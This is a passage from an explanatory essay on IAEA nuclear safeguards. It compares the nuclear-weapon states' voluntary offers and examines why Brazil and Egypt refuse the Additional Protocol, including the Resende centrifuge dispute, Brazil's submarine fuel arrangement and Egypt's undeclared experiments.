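Most countries have accepted the protocol anyway. The IAEA reported that it was in force in 144 states on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had comprehensive agreements, and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, according to a European Union statement that June, which would make 146 if nothing else had changed. Among the 64 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities, Carlson counted 54 with a protocol in 2021 and another four that had signed but not ratified one.

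### A voluntary offer agreement, step by step

The list a nuclear-weapon state draws up covers only facilities. The state does not have to report all the nuclear material in the country, so the IAEA has no national total to check the list against.

At any plant it selects, the agency follows the usual sequence of design information, accounts and routine visits. But because inspectors see only the selected plants, they cannot establish whether the country as a whole has diverted nuclear material.

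A nuclear-weapon state can also withdraw material from a selected plant, rather than take the whole facility off the list, if it gives the notice its agreement requires. States do use this right. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) quotes the IAEA's finding for 2022 that no withdrawals had taken place in France, Russia or Britain, which leaves China and the United States as the nuclear-weapon states where withdrawals could have taken place that year.

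For the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA concludes each year that nuclear material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as its agreement allows. This conclusion gives little assurance because it can hold even if the state has removed the material.

Britain's offer has the same kind of national security exclusion as the American one, and each government judges for itself what that covers.

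The IAEA has been selective about applying safeguards in nuclear-weapon states because it has so little to learn from them. During Mohamed ElBaradei's time as director general, which ended in 2009, officials repeatedly told Hibbs that they would add safeguards in a nuclear-weapon state only if there was a specific benefit or a member state paid. The United States paid the agency to watch it dilute highly enriched uranium. China has a Russian-supplied enrichment plant under safeguards because Russia included that requirement in the supply agreement. Some French and British plutonium is under safeguards because commercial reprocessing contracts require it.

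Liou also notes that when a nuclear-weapon state ships material to a country with comprehensive safeguards, inspectors can save effort by measuring and sealing it before it leaves. In several of these cases, then, the IAEA inspects a nuclear-weapon state to benefit a customer, a supplier or its own work elsewhere.

### The five compared

The five states' offers and protocols differ considerably.

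| State | What it offers | Facilities selected in 2024 | Complementary access under its protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All civilian facilities | 1 storage site | Similar to that in non-nuclear-weapon states |
| United Kingdom | All civilian facilities | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage sites | Limited |
| France | A narrower range | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
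| China | A narrower range | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| Russia | A narrower range | 1 storage site | None |

The facility counts come from the IAEA's annual report for 2024, as Hiroshima Prefecture reports them. They are the same as the counts for 2022.

The United States offers the most to inspectors on paper but, with Russia, has the fewest sites selected for inspection. The United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to host a complementary access visit, although its protocol has a national security exclusion that a non-nuclear-weapon state could not claim. France offered less on paper but has three of its most sensitive plants under inspection: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a plant at Marcoule that makes fuel containing plutonium.

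Even where the IAEA does inspect in France and Britain, the burden is light. Its inspectors made ten visits to the three French plants in 2024, totalling 61 person-days. Britain's nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections that year. Euratom inspects all civilian nuclear material in France, so French operators are used to regular inspection. Britain left Euratom when it left the European Union.

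The French and British protocols are mainly designed to help the IAEA detect secret programmes in other countries, so they give the agency information about dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states but only limited access within France and Britain. China and Russia agreed to supply some information but not to accept extra visits. India's protocol is similar to theirs, although India is outside the NPT.

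Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and, unlike Russia, joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In 2019 it had 38 facilities under safeguards, according to the IAEA (2020).

### Would inspecting the five be worth the money?

Because the five nuclear-weapon states can make weapons anyway, Hibbs considers safeguarding one more plant in one of them to be of little or no value in most cases. But the cost would be substantial.

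In 1996 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that putting all nuclear materials under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year at about 875 locations. At the time, the IAEA needed 8,200 person-days a year for all its work. A few years earlier, the agency had calculated internally that covering only the civilian activities of the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget.

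These figures assume that inspectors cover every location, at about 40 person-days each. A smaller programme could concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants, since a state needs one of these to produce material for a bomb. In June 2013, one member of the IAEA's Board asked the five nuclear-weapon states for wider offers of this sort. The 61 person-days in France suggest that such a programme need not be prohibitively expensive, though Euratom's inspectors were already doing much of the work there.

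Inspecting a single plant, such as Eunice, would verify very little, partly because the voluntary offers are so small. Inspecting all the civilian plants would show whether civilian industry was supplying the weapons programme. Hibbs makes this point too.

Inspecting civilian plants in nuclear-weapon states would matter much more under a treaty that banned further production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs need. President Bill Clinton proposed one in 1993. Diverting material from those plants would then be a violation that inspectors could catch. In 2013 people in Vienna told Hibbs that verifying such a treaty might cost three times the IAEA's safeguards budget, or more than $300 million a year. That is very little compared with what the five nuclear-weapon states spend on the weapons themselves. Governments have yet to agree on the treaty, so the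 inspections would not bring this benefit until they do.

A related argument for inspecting the five nuclear-weapon states is that it would help prepare for disarmament. If they ever gave up their weapons, inspectors would have to establish how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state had made over several decades, and would do this badly if they had never seen the accounts. Starting with civilian plants would help a bit, although the largest uncertainties would be in the military stocks.

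The equity argument for inspecting nuclear-weapon states does not depend on catching anyone. The commercial complaint of the 1960s still has some force, and Chinese operators now escape most of the inspection burden, as American ones do. But IAEA members share the agency's costs, so they would all pay for symbolic inspections from which inspectors would learn nothing. According to Hibbs, neither the rich members nor the developing countries with little to inspect wanted to pay for that. The five nuclear-weapon states could pay for their own inspections, but one Board member warned that relying on such contributions threatens the agency's impartiality.

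The argument about fissile material seems the best of these, because inspectors would have a real task. The equity argument is better as an objection to the exemption than as a plan for spending the IAEA's current budget.

### What the other states have asked for

At NPT review conferences since the 1980s, non-nuclear-weapon states have regularly asked for wider inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, makes the broadest request. It called on the five to accept comprehensive safeguards in 2023 and again in a working paper for a 2025 preparatory meeting. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a smaller group that includes Japan and Germany, has asked more modestly for wider use of the existing offers.

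In 2010, all parties to the NPT agreed to call for wider safeguards on peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states. Action 30 of that year's review conference specified that this should happen under those states' voluntary offers, as economically as possible, and with regard to the IAEA's resources. These qualifications made the request easy for the five states to accept and to meet.

Action 30, which asked the nuclear-weapon states to open a few more plants to inspectors, also stressed that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply universally once all nuclear weapons are gone. This second part has been more useful to critics of the Additional Protocol because it gives other states an argument for waiting. Brazil quoted it in 2025 while arguing that the protocol is voluntary.

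The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021 without any of the five nuclear-weapon states, reverses the usual inequality. It requires a state that gives up nuclear weapons to accept what amounts to a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, while a state that never had them need only keep the safeguards obligations it had when the treaty took effect. Carlson calls the difference unjustifiable and attributes it to a small but influential group of negotiators who opposed requiring the protocol.

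Many states want fairer inspection, but Hibbs judges that developing countries and most other non-nuclear-weapon states care far more about disarmament. He doubts that opening more American or Russian plants to inspectors would persuade the critical holdouts to support a ban on nuclear tests or on making fissile material.

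## Why has Brazil resisted wider nuclear inspections?

Brazil has never signed an Additional Protocol, and its diplomats usually give the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm as the reason. But its most public dispute with the IAEA was over whether inspectors could see the centrifuges in a new enrichment plant.

### The panels at Resende

The plant is at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. According to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, the state nuclear company hired the Brazilian navy in 2000 to build it with centrifuges the navy had designed.

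IAEA inspectors visited in February and March 2004, before the plant held any uranium, and found panels around the centrifuges. Morrison reports in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that the panels hid both the spinning rotors and their casings. The inspectors wanted a full view, but Brazil refused. It instead offered tests of the uranium entering and leaving the plant and of the surrounding area, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*.

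Brazilian officials pointed out that they had covered the centrifuges at an earlier pilot plant without consequences. Critics replied that a pilot plant makes very little enriched uranium, while a diversion from an industrial plant might go unnoticed. That October an article in *Science* estimated that Resende could produce enough uranium-235 for five or six warheads a year, a charge Brazil vigorously denied.

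Inspectors at a centrifuge plant can ask at short notice to enter the hall where the machines stand. One of Brazil's reported concerns was that two hours' notice would not leave enough time to cover the sensitive parts. Permanent panels removed that concern, but they also prevented inspectors from ever seeing what was behind them.

Three IAEA officials returned on 19 October. Brazil let them see pipes and valves but kept other components covered. After another IAEA visit in mid-November, Eduardo Campos, the science minister, said that small-scale enrichment would begin by the end of 2004. ElBaradei said the next day that the arrangement would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*.

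The terms are confidential, but Morrison cites reports that Brazil agreed to smaller panels and to closer monitoring of the points where uranium gas enters and leaves. The IAEA dropped its request for unrestricted access. Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. Brazil formally opened the plant in May 2006.

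### What inspectors can learn without seeing a rotor

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so pipes connect many of them into a cascade. Uranium goes in as feed and comes out as enriched product and depleted "tails", all in cylinders that inspectors can weigh and sample.

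Two sums then have to balance:

feed = product + tails

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails

Suppose the plant enriches natural uranium to 4% and leaves tails of 0.3%. Each tonne of product takes about nine tonnes of feed, which contain 64 kilograms of uranium-235. About 40 kilograms should end up in the product and 24 in the tails. If the operator secretly removes some of the uranium-235, the amounts in the product and tails will add up to less than the amount in the feed.

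As with reprocessing, measurement error matters more as the plant grows. An enrichment plant that makes 20 tonnes of product a year takes in about 1,280 kilograms of uranium-235, so a 0.2% error is about 2.6 kilograms. At a plant ten times as large, the same percentage error would roughly equal the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors can also measure the flow at the feed and withdrawal points between stocktakings, so they don't have to wait months for a discrepancy to appear. Swipe samples can pick up the microscopic particles that enrichment plants shed, and a few highly enriched ones would show that the operator had enriched uranium well beyond 4%.

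Inspectors can do all of this without seeing the rotors. The main weakness is that their accounting covers only the uranium they know about. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the usual 4% and take it out through a hidden connection. The accounts would still balance, and the particles would look normal.

The pipes and valves mattered so much because inspectors could see in them an extra withdrawal point, or changes that let the operator run cascades one after another to reach higher enrichment. Seeing the machines would also be useful, because their size and number help inspectors estimate how much the plant can process. Large panels could hide a connection, so shrinking them was a real concession.

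The settlement looks technically defensible, though outsiders cannot check the confidential details. Even a complete view of Resende would not have revealed a secret plant elsewhere. The Additional Protocol addresses that risk, but Brazil did not accept the protocol as part of the settlement.

### Why hide the machines?

Brazil's official explanation was that it needed to protect trade secrets. It said that its centrifuges were 25% to 30% more efficient than existing ones, partly because their rotors floated on electromagnetic bearings. Both governments and inspectors could cite the safeguards agreement, which requires the IAEA to protect technological secrets and request only the minimum information it needs, but also gives the agency the right to verify that no nuclear material is missing.

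The secrecy prevented outsiders from testing the efficiency claim. The business case was also poor. Morrison puts the plant's cost at $180 million and the fuel savings at $10 million to $12 million a year, so recovering the construction cost would take 15 to 18 years, even before operating costs. Brazil did not expect to export enriched uranium until 2015.

Still, Brazil's centrifuge design could be good even if the plant was a bad investment. The settlement gives the official explanation some support, because Brazil gave way on the pipes and the flow of gas, which matter most for catching diversion, but not on the bearings, which it said were of a new design.

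A less flattering theory was that the panels hid the origin of the design, which was persistently rumoured to have come from Urenco or Pakistan. The former inspector David Albright alleged that Germans had helped with an earlier Brazilian centrifuge. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, reportedly told a Brazilian newspaper that IAEA officials suspected a link to A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Brazilian scientist called the accusation "absurd".

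Some German help is plausible, since Brazil had hired German-trained technicians and secretly imported a West German lathe for making centrifuges. The evidence for the Khan story is much weaker, because it comes from a newspaper report in which one man described other people's speculation. The panels are not evidence either way, since they would hide a bearing whether its design was borrowed or original.

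Pride made compromise harder under either theory. Campos called the technology "100 percent Brazilian", and the navy's centrifuges had become a symbol of what the country could do without foreign help. *An Evolving Identity* (Kassenova, 2014), which draws on two years of conversations with Brazilian officials, academics and industry figures, traces the country's search for nuclear self-reliance partly to US actions in the 1970s. The United States announced that it would soon stop taking new orders for enriched fuel, and it then tried to block Brazil's purchase of a complete fuel cycle from West Germany.

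In a speech on 11 February 2004, President George W. Bush gave Brazil a new grievance by proposing that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that already had full-scale, working plants. He worried that a country could build a civilian plant legally, leave the NPT and switch to making bomb material. Enriching uranium to 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

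Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende was unfinished, so Bush's policy would have put Brazil among the states denied sensitive nuclear technology. One of its diplomats complained to *The Washington Post* about treaties that were "discriminatory in their intent." Squassoni and Fite report a complaint that the policy would create yet another class of state, one without nuclear weapons but "trusted" with sensitive technology.

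Bush's speech probably explains the tone of the dispute better than its cause, because Brazil had been covering its centrifuges since the pilot plant, long before he spoke. His proposal may even have given Brazil a reason to settle the dispute, since a working plant would be harder to forbid.

Washington did not press Brazil. When Secretary of State Colin Powell visited in October, he called Resende a matter between Brazil and the IAEA. Wolfsthal and Williams (2004), in *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation*, objected that this undercut inspectors who were seeking more cooperation from Iran. They had reason to fear that other governments would demand the same exception. But they did not think Brazil was seeking a bomb, and so conceded Brazil's point that its conduct had given little cause for alarm.

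### The case against the Additional Protocol

In 2004 Brazil had not yet ruled out a protocol. In May its ambassador in Washington, Roberto Abdenur, said that the government was reviewing one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*. He wanted recognition of Brazil's "special situation" as a country that had abandoned a weapons programme. In October the foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said that Brazil would delay signing because it did not want to reveal its technological advances yet (Marra, 2004, *Amorim*).

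Brazil had at first delayed wider inspections to protect its technology. Its position hardened in December 2008, when it adopted a national defence strategy that ruled out any addition to its NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on their own disarmament.

Kassenova considers the nuclear powers' failure to disarm the primary reason for Brazil's refusal. Amorim was already making this argument in April 2004, when he told legislators that Brazil had kept its promises but the nuclear powers had not kept theirs (Agência Brasil, *Celso Amorim*, 2004). While running for president in 2002, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva compared the NPT to being asked to disarm and keep a slingshot while the other man has a cannon.

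Brazil's resistance has not led the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, and it seems unlikely to, because the United States and Russia lose very little when inspectors see less of Brazil. The defence strategy also sets no threshold for how much disarmament would be enough. The world's warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of that fall came before Brazil adopted the strategy in 2008. Brazil's complaint is stronger now than it was then because New START has ended.

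The argument is stronger as an objection to changing the deal. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil joined the NPT on the assumption that it would not have to accept safeguards beyond those it already had. However, it joined in 1998, a year after the IAEA's Board approved the model protocol, so it knew that wider inspections were coming but also that the protocol was optional.

Since 1988, Brazil's constitution has allowed nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes. Few countries have bound themselves in this way, but a legal ban doesn't show whether people obey it. José Luiz Santana, a former head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, said in 2005 that the military had kept working towards a bomb until 1990. The Brazilian government vehemently denied a related claim that the military had obtained enriched uranium for a bomb. If Santana was right about the dates, the work continued for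 about two years under the constitutional ban.

Brazil argues that it already has two sets of inspectors, the IAEA's and those of ABACC, the agency it shares with Argentina. In a working paper, Brazil (2022) said that the two countries were among the most inspected in the world. But two sets of inspectors checking the same declared material may not find undeclared material. Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of "declared nuclear material", which is the most the IAEA can conclude about a country without an Additional Protocol.

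The Argentine inspectors know Brazil's industry well, which makes up for some of the missing access, but only if other countries trust them to report violations by a friendly neighbour.

**Naval secrets.** The navy is unusually important in Brazil's nuclear industry. According to Kassenova, Brazil is the only non-nuclear-weapon state whose military leases enrichment technology to the civilian programme. The Additional Protocol would therefore give inspectors more access to the navy's work, including its manufacture of centrifuge parts.

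Managed access lets states protect sensitive technology during inspections, and Brazil and the IAEA were able to agree on what to cover at Resende. Australia and South Korea both have Additional Protocols and plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines. But neither has a home-grown enrichment industry that runs on navy technology, so Brazil does have more to protect.

Some Brazilians have suggested a protocol with a national security exclusion like the American one. This would answer the naval objection, but it would give Brazil a privilege that the Additional Protocol system reserves for nuclear-weapon states. One diplomat said in 2004 that the extra measures were unnecessary for an open democracy with a good record. That may be true of Brazil, but somebody would have to decide which countries qualify, and Brazil dislikes that kind of sorting in the NPT.

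Kassenova found Brazilian officials and experts debating whether to sign an additional protocol. Brazil's disagreement with other countries is partly about which safeguards are standard under the NPT. Brazil maintains that the standard is still a comprehensive safeguards agreement, while Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2025) told the IAEA's Board that it is now that agreement plus an additional protocol.

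### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil has been trying to build a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s. It would carry conventional weapons, and the navy wants it to patrol a large coastal zone that contains most of the country's oil and gas. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the boat, named *Álvaro Alberto*, is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

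Inspectors cannot board a submarine on patrol to count its uranium, and measuring the fuel closely could reveal how the reactor performs. But if nobody checks the fuel, a country could claim that uranium was aboard a submarine when it was somewhere else.

Article 13 of Brazil's safeguards agreement sets out "special procedures" for nuclear material used in propulsion. These replace ordinary safeguards while the material is in use, and the state must promise that it will not go into a weapon. ABACC would keep records of the amount and composition of the uranium the programme used. Ordinary safeguards would apply again once the spent fuel reached long-term dry storage.

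The equivalent provision in most other countries' agreements, Article 14, refers to the non-application of safeguards to material in non-peaceful activities. Brazil and Argentina instead agreed in 1991 that naval propulsion counts as a peaceful use. This wording helps Brazil argue that it is adapting inspection to a submarine rather than exempting uranium from it. The practical effect depends on what inspectors will be allowed to measure, which the negotiators have not settled.

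The talks have moved slowly. The IAEA's *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024) gives the following sequence:

- In December 2021, Brazil told the agency that it wanted to negotiate an arrangement.
- In May 2022, it submitted a proposal and preliminary talks began.
- In late 2022, IAEA staff visited the sites and presented their own ideas for verification.
- In September 2024, Brazil supplied updated design information for a prototype reactor on land, and inspectors tried out a way of checking the building without exposing secrets.

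By November 2025 Japan's mission said the technical discussions had accelerated, but in May 2026 Brazil was still describing them as consultations. Once the two sides have a text, the IAEA's director general will send it to the Board for "appropriate action", a phrase that does not specify how much power the Board would have to change the text.

The Additional Protocol has come up in these talks through France, a nuclear-weapon state that has helped Brazil with the submarine's non-nuclear parts since 2008. In May 2024 the IAEA asked Paris for any relevant information under France's protocol, and the French government replied that it would keep reporting whatever its obligations covered. Brazil has no such protocol, so the agency could not ask it for information in the same way.

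### The comparison with Australia

In 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia is a non-nuclear-weapon state like Brazil, so it also needs a special arrangement with the IAEA.

Brazil's papers do not name AUKUS, but they invite comparison with it by stressing that Brazil is designing its own submarine, reactor and fuel, and that the fuel will be low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb. Judged by the fuel alone, Brazil's plan looks safer than AUKUS, because American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium and Australia will receive its reactors already fuelled.

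The comparison changes when it includes the rest of each country's nuclear industry, and neither programme is clearly safer in every respect. Australia has no enrichment plant and has promised not to build one for this programme. Its partners plan to supply the reactors as sealed units, which would make the fuel difficult to remove. Australia also has an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look more widely for undeclared work. Brazil will have less dangerous fuel, but it can enrich uranium further and gives the IAEA fewer ways to look for a secret site.

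China has repeatedly objected to AUKUS at the IAEA's Board. In September 2026 the three partners called these objections politically motivated, according to a speech published by the British foreign ministry, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They said that the NPT permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment level for naval propulsion, as long as the states meet their safeguards obligations. Australia's arrangement was not ready, and they promised to bring it to the Board when it was.

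Although Brazil and Australia are competitors in this argument, both want to negotiate with the IAEA's staff in private, without other governments rewriting the terms. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna welcomed Brazil's cooperation with the agency and opposed any parallel process for settling the rules.

Other countries have reason to watch whether inspectors accept any gaps for Brazil or Australia. South Korea formally told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted talks on its own submarines, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). Any such gap would be an obvious starting point for those talks.

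### The price of refusing

The refusal has somewhat reduced Brazil's credibility. At Resende it led to months of suspicion and comparisons with Iran, which Brazilian officials resented. It still prevents the IAEA from concluding that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. That could make it harder to win acceptance for a submarine arrangement, because checking the declared fuel would do little to rule out a secret supply.

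Evidence that Brazil has suffered materially for its resistance is harder to find. The United States backed a Brazilian diplomat to chair the 2005 NPT review conference while the Resende dispute continued. The main group of nuclear exporters later accepted ABACC as a substitute for a protocol. In August 2025 Brazil signed submarine contracts worth more than €526 million with the French company Naval Group, according to Naval News' *Brazil's nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group*. The submarine is late, but the navy attributes this to a lack of money rather than foreign punishment.

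In return, Brazil kept its enrichment plant and some of its secrets, and avoided a permanent new duty that it thought unfair. It has not obtained the disarmament it demands. Brazil could support that demand in other ways, and in 2017 it voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its Congress received the treaty in 2018 but had still not approved it in 2023, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Brazil*. Even ratifying the treaty would not commit Brazil to an additional protocol.

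All this makes Brazil's sincerity difficult to judge from its conduct. It has plenty to inspect and has given its reasons in public for two decades, which suggests that the complaint about unequal treatment is more than an excuse. But refusing has also protected the navy and done Brazil fairly little harm, so the same government might have refused even if it had no objection to the NPT's two classes of states. Its sincerity would be easier to judge if the Board made approval of the submarine arrangement depend on a protocol, because Brazil would then have to forgo that approval to keep refusing.

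## Why does Egypt refuse the Additional Protocol?

Egypt also refuses to sign an Additional Protocol, but its main complaint is about Israel rather than the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1982. Israel has never joined the treaty and refuses to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects a small Israeli research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, which outside experts think produced plutonium for bombs.

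Israel has to accept less inspection than Egypt simply because it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had not exploded a nuclear device by the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up any nuclear weapons it has. Egypt is therefore also asking Israel to disarm when it asks it to accept the same inspections.

### The promise of 1995

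The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its parties had to decide whether to extend it. Egypt, which had been calling for a Middle East without nuclear weapons since 1974, threatened to withhold its support because Israel had not joined the treaty. According to a Washington Institute analysis from the time, an indefinite extension needed an absolute majority, and Egypt might turn the Arab League's 22 members against extension. One American option was to have Israel issue a "statement of intent" about the NPT.

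Egypt got a resolution on the Middle East at the 1995 conference where the parties to the NPT extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In the resolution, the parties called on every state in the region to join the NPT and put its nuclear facilities under comprehensive safeguards. They also endorsed a regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored the text, which did not name Israel.

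Egypt regards the resolution and the treaty's extension as a trade, with good reason. In 2010 the NPT's parties agreed that the resolution was an essential part of the deal behind the extension, and Egypt often reminds them of this. But Israel was not part of that deal, and the resolution's three sponsors had promised to work for something only Israel could deliver. Egypt had also lost its best threat, because a permanent treaty needs no further votes on extension.

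### The walkout

The 2010 review conference called for a 2012 meeting of all Middle Eastern states to discuss the zone. The organisers took almost 17 months to appoint a facilitator, the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava, and then postponed the meeting without setting a new date. Egypt said they did not consult the region's states, all but one of which had agreed to attend.

On 29 April 2013, Egypt's Ambassador Hisham Badr complained at an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva that Egypt could not continue to "attend meetings and agree on outcomes that do not get implemented" and still be expected to honour its own concessions (Fihn 2013, *Discussions about consultations for convening a conference*). His delegation left for the rest of the session while the chair was still replying.

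The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Walkout* (2013) calls the walkout unprecedented in the treaty's history. Other Arab states had reportedly considered a boycott but thought they had more to lose than to gain. Some delegates felt that one country's absence did little damage. Canada had argued that day that outsiders could not impose a zone on the region, and that the region's states should not use the issue to single out one country.

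Egypt walked out of a meeting but stayed in the NPT. Leaving the treaty would have been a much stronger threat, but it would also have harmed Egypt far more.

### What Egypt says about the Protocol

Daily News Egypt's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections* describes a speech in which Ramzy Ezzedine Ramzy, then a deputy foreign minister, explained the refusal. He said that Egypt would accept no additional commitment while Israel chose to stay outside the NPT. He also called the Protocol "a voluntary thing," but that explains only why Egypt is free to refuse it.

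Egypt has also made broader complaints, some similar to Brazil's. In *Some principal and substantive issues relating to the effectiveness of the Treaty* (2007), it objected to additional safeguards for non-nuclear-weapon states and to nuclear cooperation with countries outside the NPT. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Egypt's UN ambassador, Maged Abdelaziz, said before the 2010 review conference that states without nuclear weapons would not take on more obligations each time disarmament advanced.

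Egypt's position has changed little since. In September 2025 the foreign ministry called for universal NPT membership and an end to double standards (Ahram Online, *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons*, 2025). In a May 2026 statement to a committee of the NPT review conference, Egypt argued that comprehensive safeguards are the only binding requirement and that making the Protocol compulsory would violate the treaty (*بيان وفد جمهورية مصر العربية*, 2026).

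Egypt also made a newer argument in the statement. The last few non-nuclear-weapon parties had concluded their safeguards agreements, so in Egypt's view all of them had now met their duty under Article III. Egypt wanted attention to turn to the countries still outside the NPT. Extra inspections would burden the states that already comply and place no comparable burden on non-parties. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that the conference ended without agreement, so it did not settle the matter.

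The Additional Protocol is meant to show whether Egypt itself has undeclared nuclear activities, which doesn't depend on Israel's conduct. Egypt is right that the burden would fall on the wrong countries if the aim were to deal with Israel.

### Does holding out work?

Egypt is refusing to accept a new obligation until others keep an older promise. This can work only if some state wants Egypt's signature enough to make concessions for it and can deliver what Egypt wants. The United States would like every country to have a protocol, but it has shielded Israel from pressure. Israel could deliver what Egypt wants, but giving up its nuclear deterrent in return for closer inspection of a neighbour that the IAEA already inspects would be a very bad trade from its point of view.

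Egypt still has some reason to hold out. It joined the NPT and later accepted the treaty's permanent extension, but Israel did not change its position either time. Egypt has few commitments left to bargain with, and signing the Protocol now would give one up for nothing in return. Refusing has also done Egypt fairly little harm. Russia has been building nuclear power reactors for it at El Dabaa since 2022, even though Egypt has no Additional Protocol.

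It's hard to find anything Egypt has gained specifically by refusing to sign the Protocol. Egyptian pressure has produced some results, including the 1995 resolution, the 2010 plan for a conference and a 2018 decision by the UN General Assembly to hold one every year until the region agrees on a zone. But the 1995 resolution came two years before the model Protocol existed, and Arab states won the 2018 decision in a vote.

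Israel has not given Egypt what it wants either. Israel did not attend the first five sessions of the UN conference, and at the sixth, in November 2025, Egypt was still urging it to attend, according to UNIDIR's *Statement by Egypt at the Sixth Session of the Conference*. The seventh session was due to open on 16 November 2026. The IAEA has been consulting Middle Eastern states about a model safeguards agreement since 1991, but according to its *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), its director general was still looking for the "common ground" needed to write one.

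Many governments at the IAEA support safeguards for all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, but fewer were willing to single out Israel. In September 2013, Arab states proposed a resolution about Israel's nuclear capabilities, which lost by 51 votes to 43, according to Common Dreams' *UN Stamps Out Measure to Reign In Nuclear Israel* (2013). Egypt's more general resolution on safeguards in the region won 120 votes in 2025, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025). The IAEA General Conference adopted another Egyptian resolution on regional safeguards in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

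Egypt's refusal may have so little effect because signing the Protocol would not meet either of the conditions Israel has set. In 1995 Israeli leaders said they would not sign the NPT while countries such as Iran and Iraq might threaten Israel's existence. By 2010 Israel had repeatedly demanded that a comprehensive regional peace come first. Human Rights Voices' *First Committee on Disarmament* reports that an Egyptian delegate responded by asking how that could happen while Israel kept building settlements.

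### The undeclared experiments

Egypt's record gives other countries a reason to want it to adopt the Protocol. In 2004 the IAEA followed up published information about undeclared nuclear work in Egypt. In February 2005 it reported that Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10% (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Egyptian scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved the irradiated material in three laboratories.

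The quantities were small. If the tetrafluoride was natural uranium, it contained about 0.36 kilograms of uranium-235, a tiny fraction of a significant quantity. The work was more worrying, because dissolving irradiated uranium is a step towards extracting plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association, Egypt had hired a foreign company in the late 1970s to build a pilot plant for separation experiments. Some of the irradiation took place between 1982 and 1988, when Egypt already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

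The IAEA found what it had seen consistent with Egypt's account of peaceful research but criticised Egypt's "repeated failures" to report, according to Arab News. Poor management may explain many of these failures. Egypt told the agency in 2004 that its atomic energy authority lacked the means to control all nuclear work in the country. Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt* reports that after a 2006 decree gave the authority more power, a national search found more undocumented material.

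Even without a protocol, inspectors uncovered the experiments, but many years late. A protocol might have revealed them sooner and helped the Egyptian government find out what its own laboratories held.

The experiments do not prove that Egypt's complaint about Israel is a pretext. In 1993, more than a decade before the IAEA's questions, Egypt was already refusing to join another arms control treaty because of Israel. But officials could sincerely resent Israel's exemption and also prefer to avoid close inspection.

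### The neighbours that signed

Other Arab states face the same regional inequality and have accepted the Protocol. Jordan, which borders Israel, has had an Additional Protocol in force since 1998. The United Arab Emirates has one too, and in May 2025 its mission to the UN called the Protocol "indispensable" for assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material.

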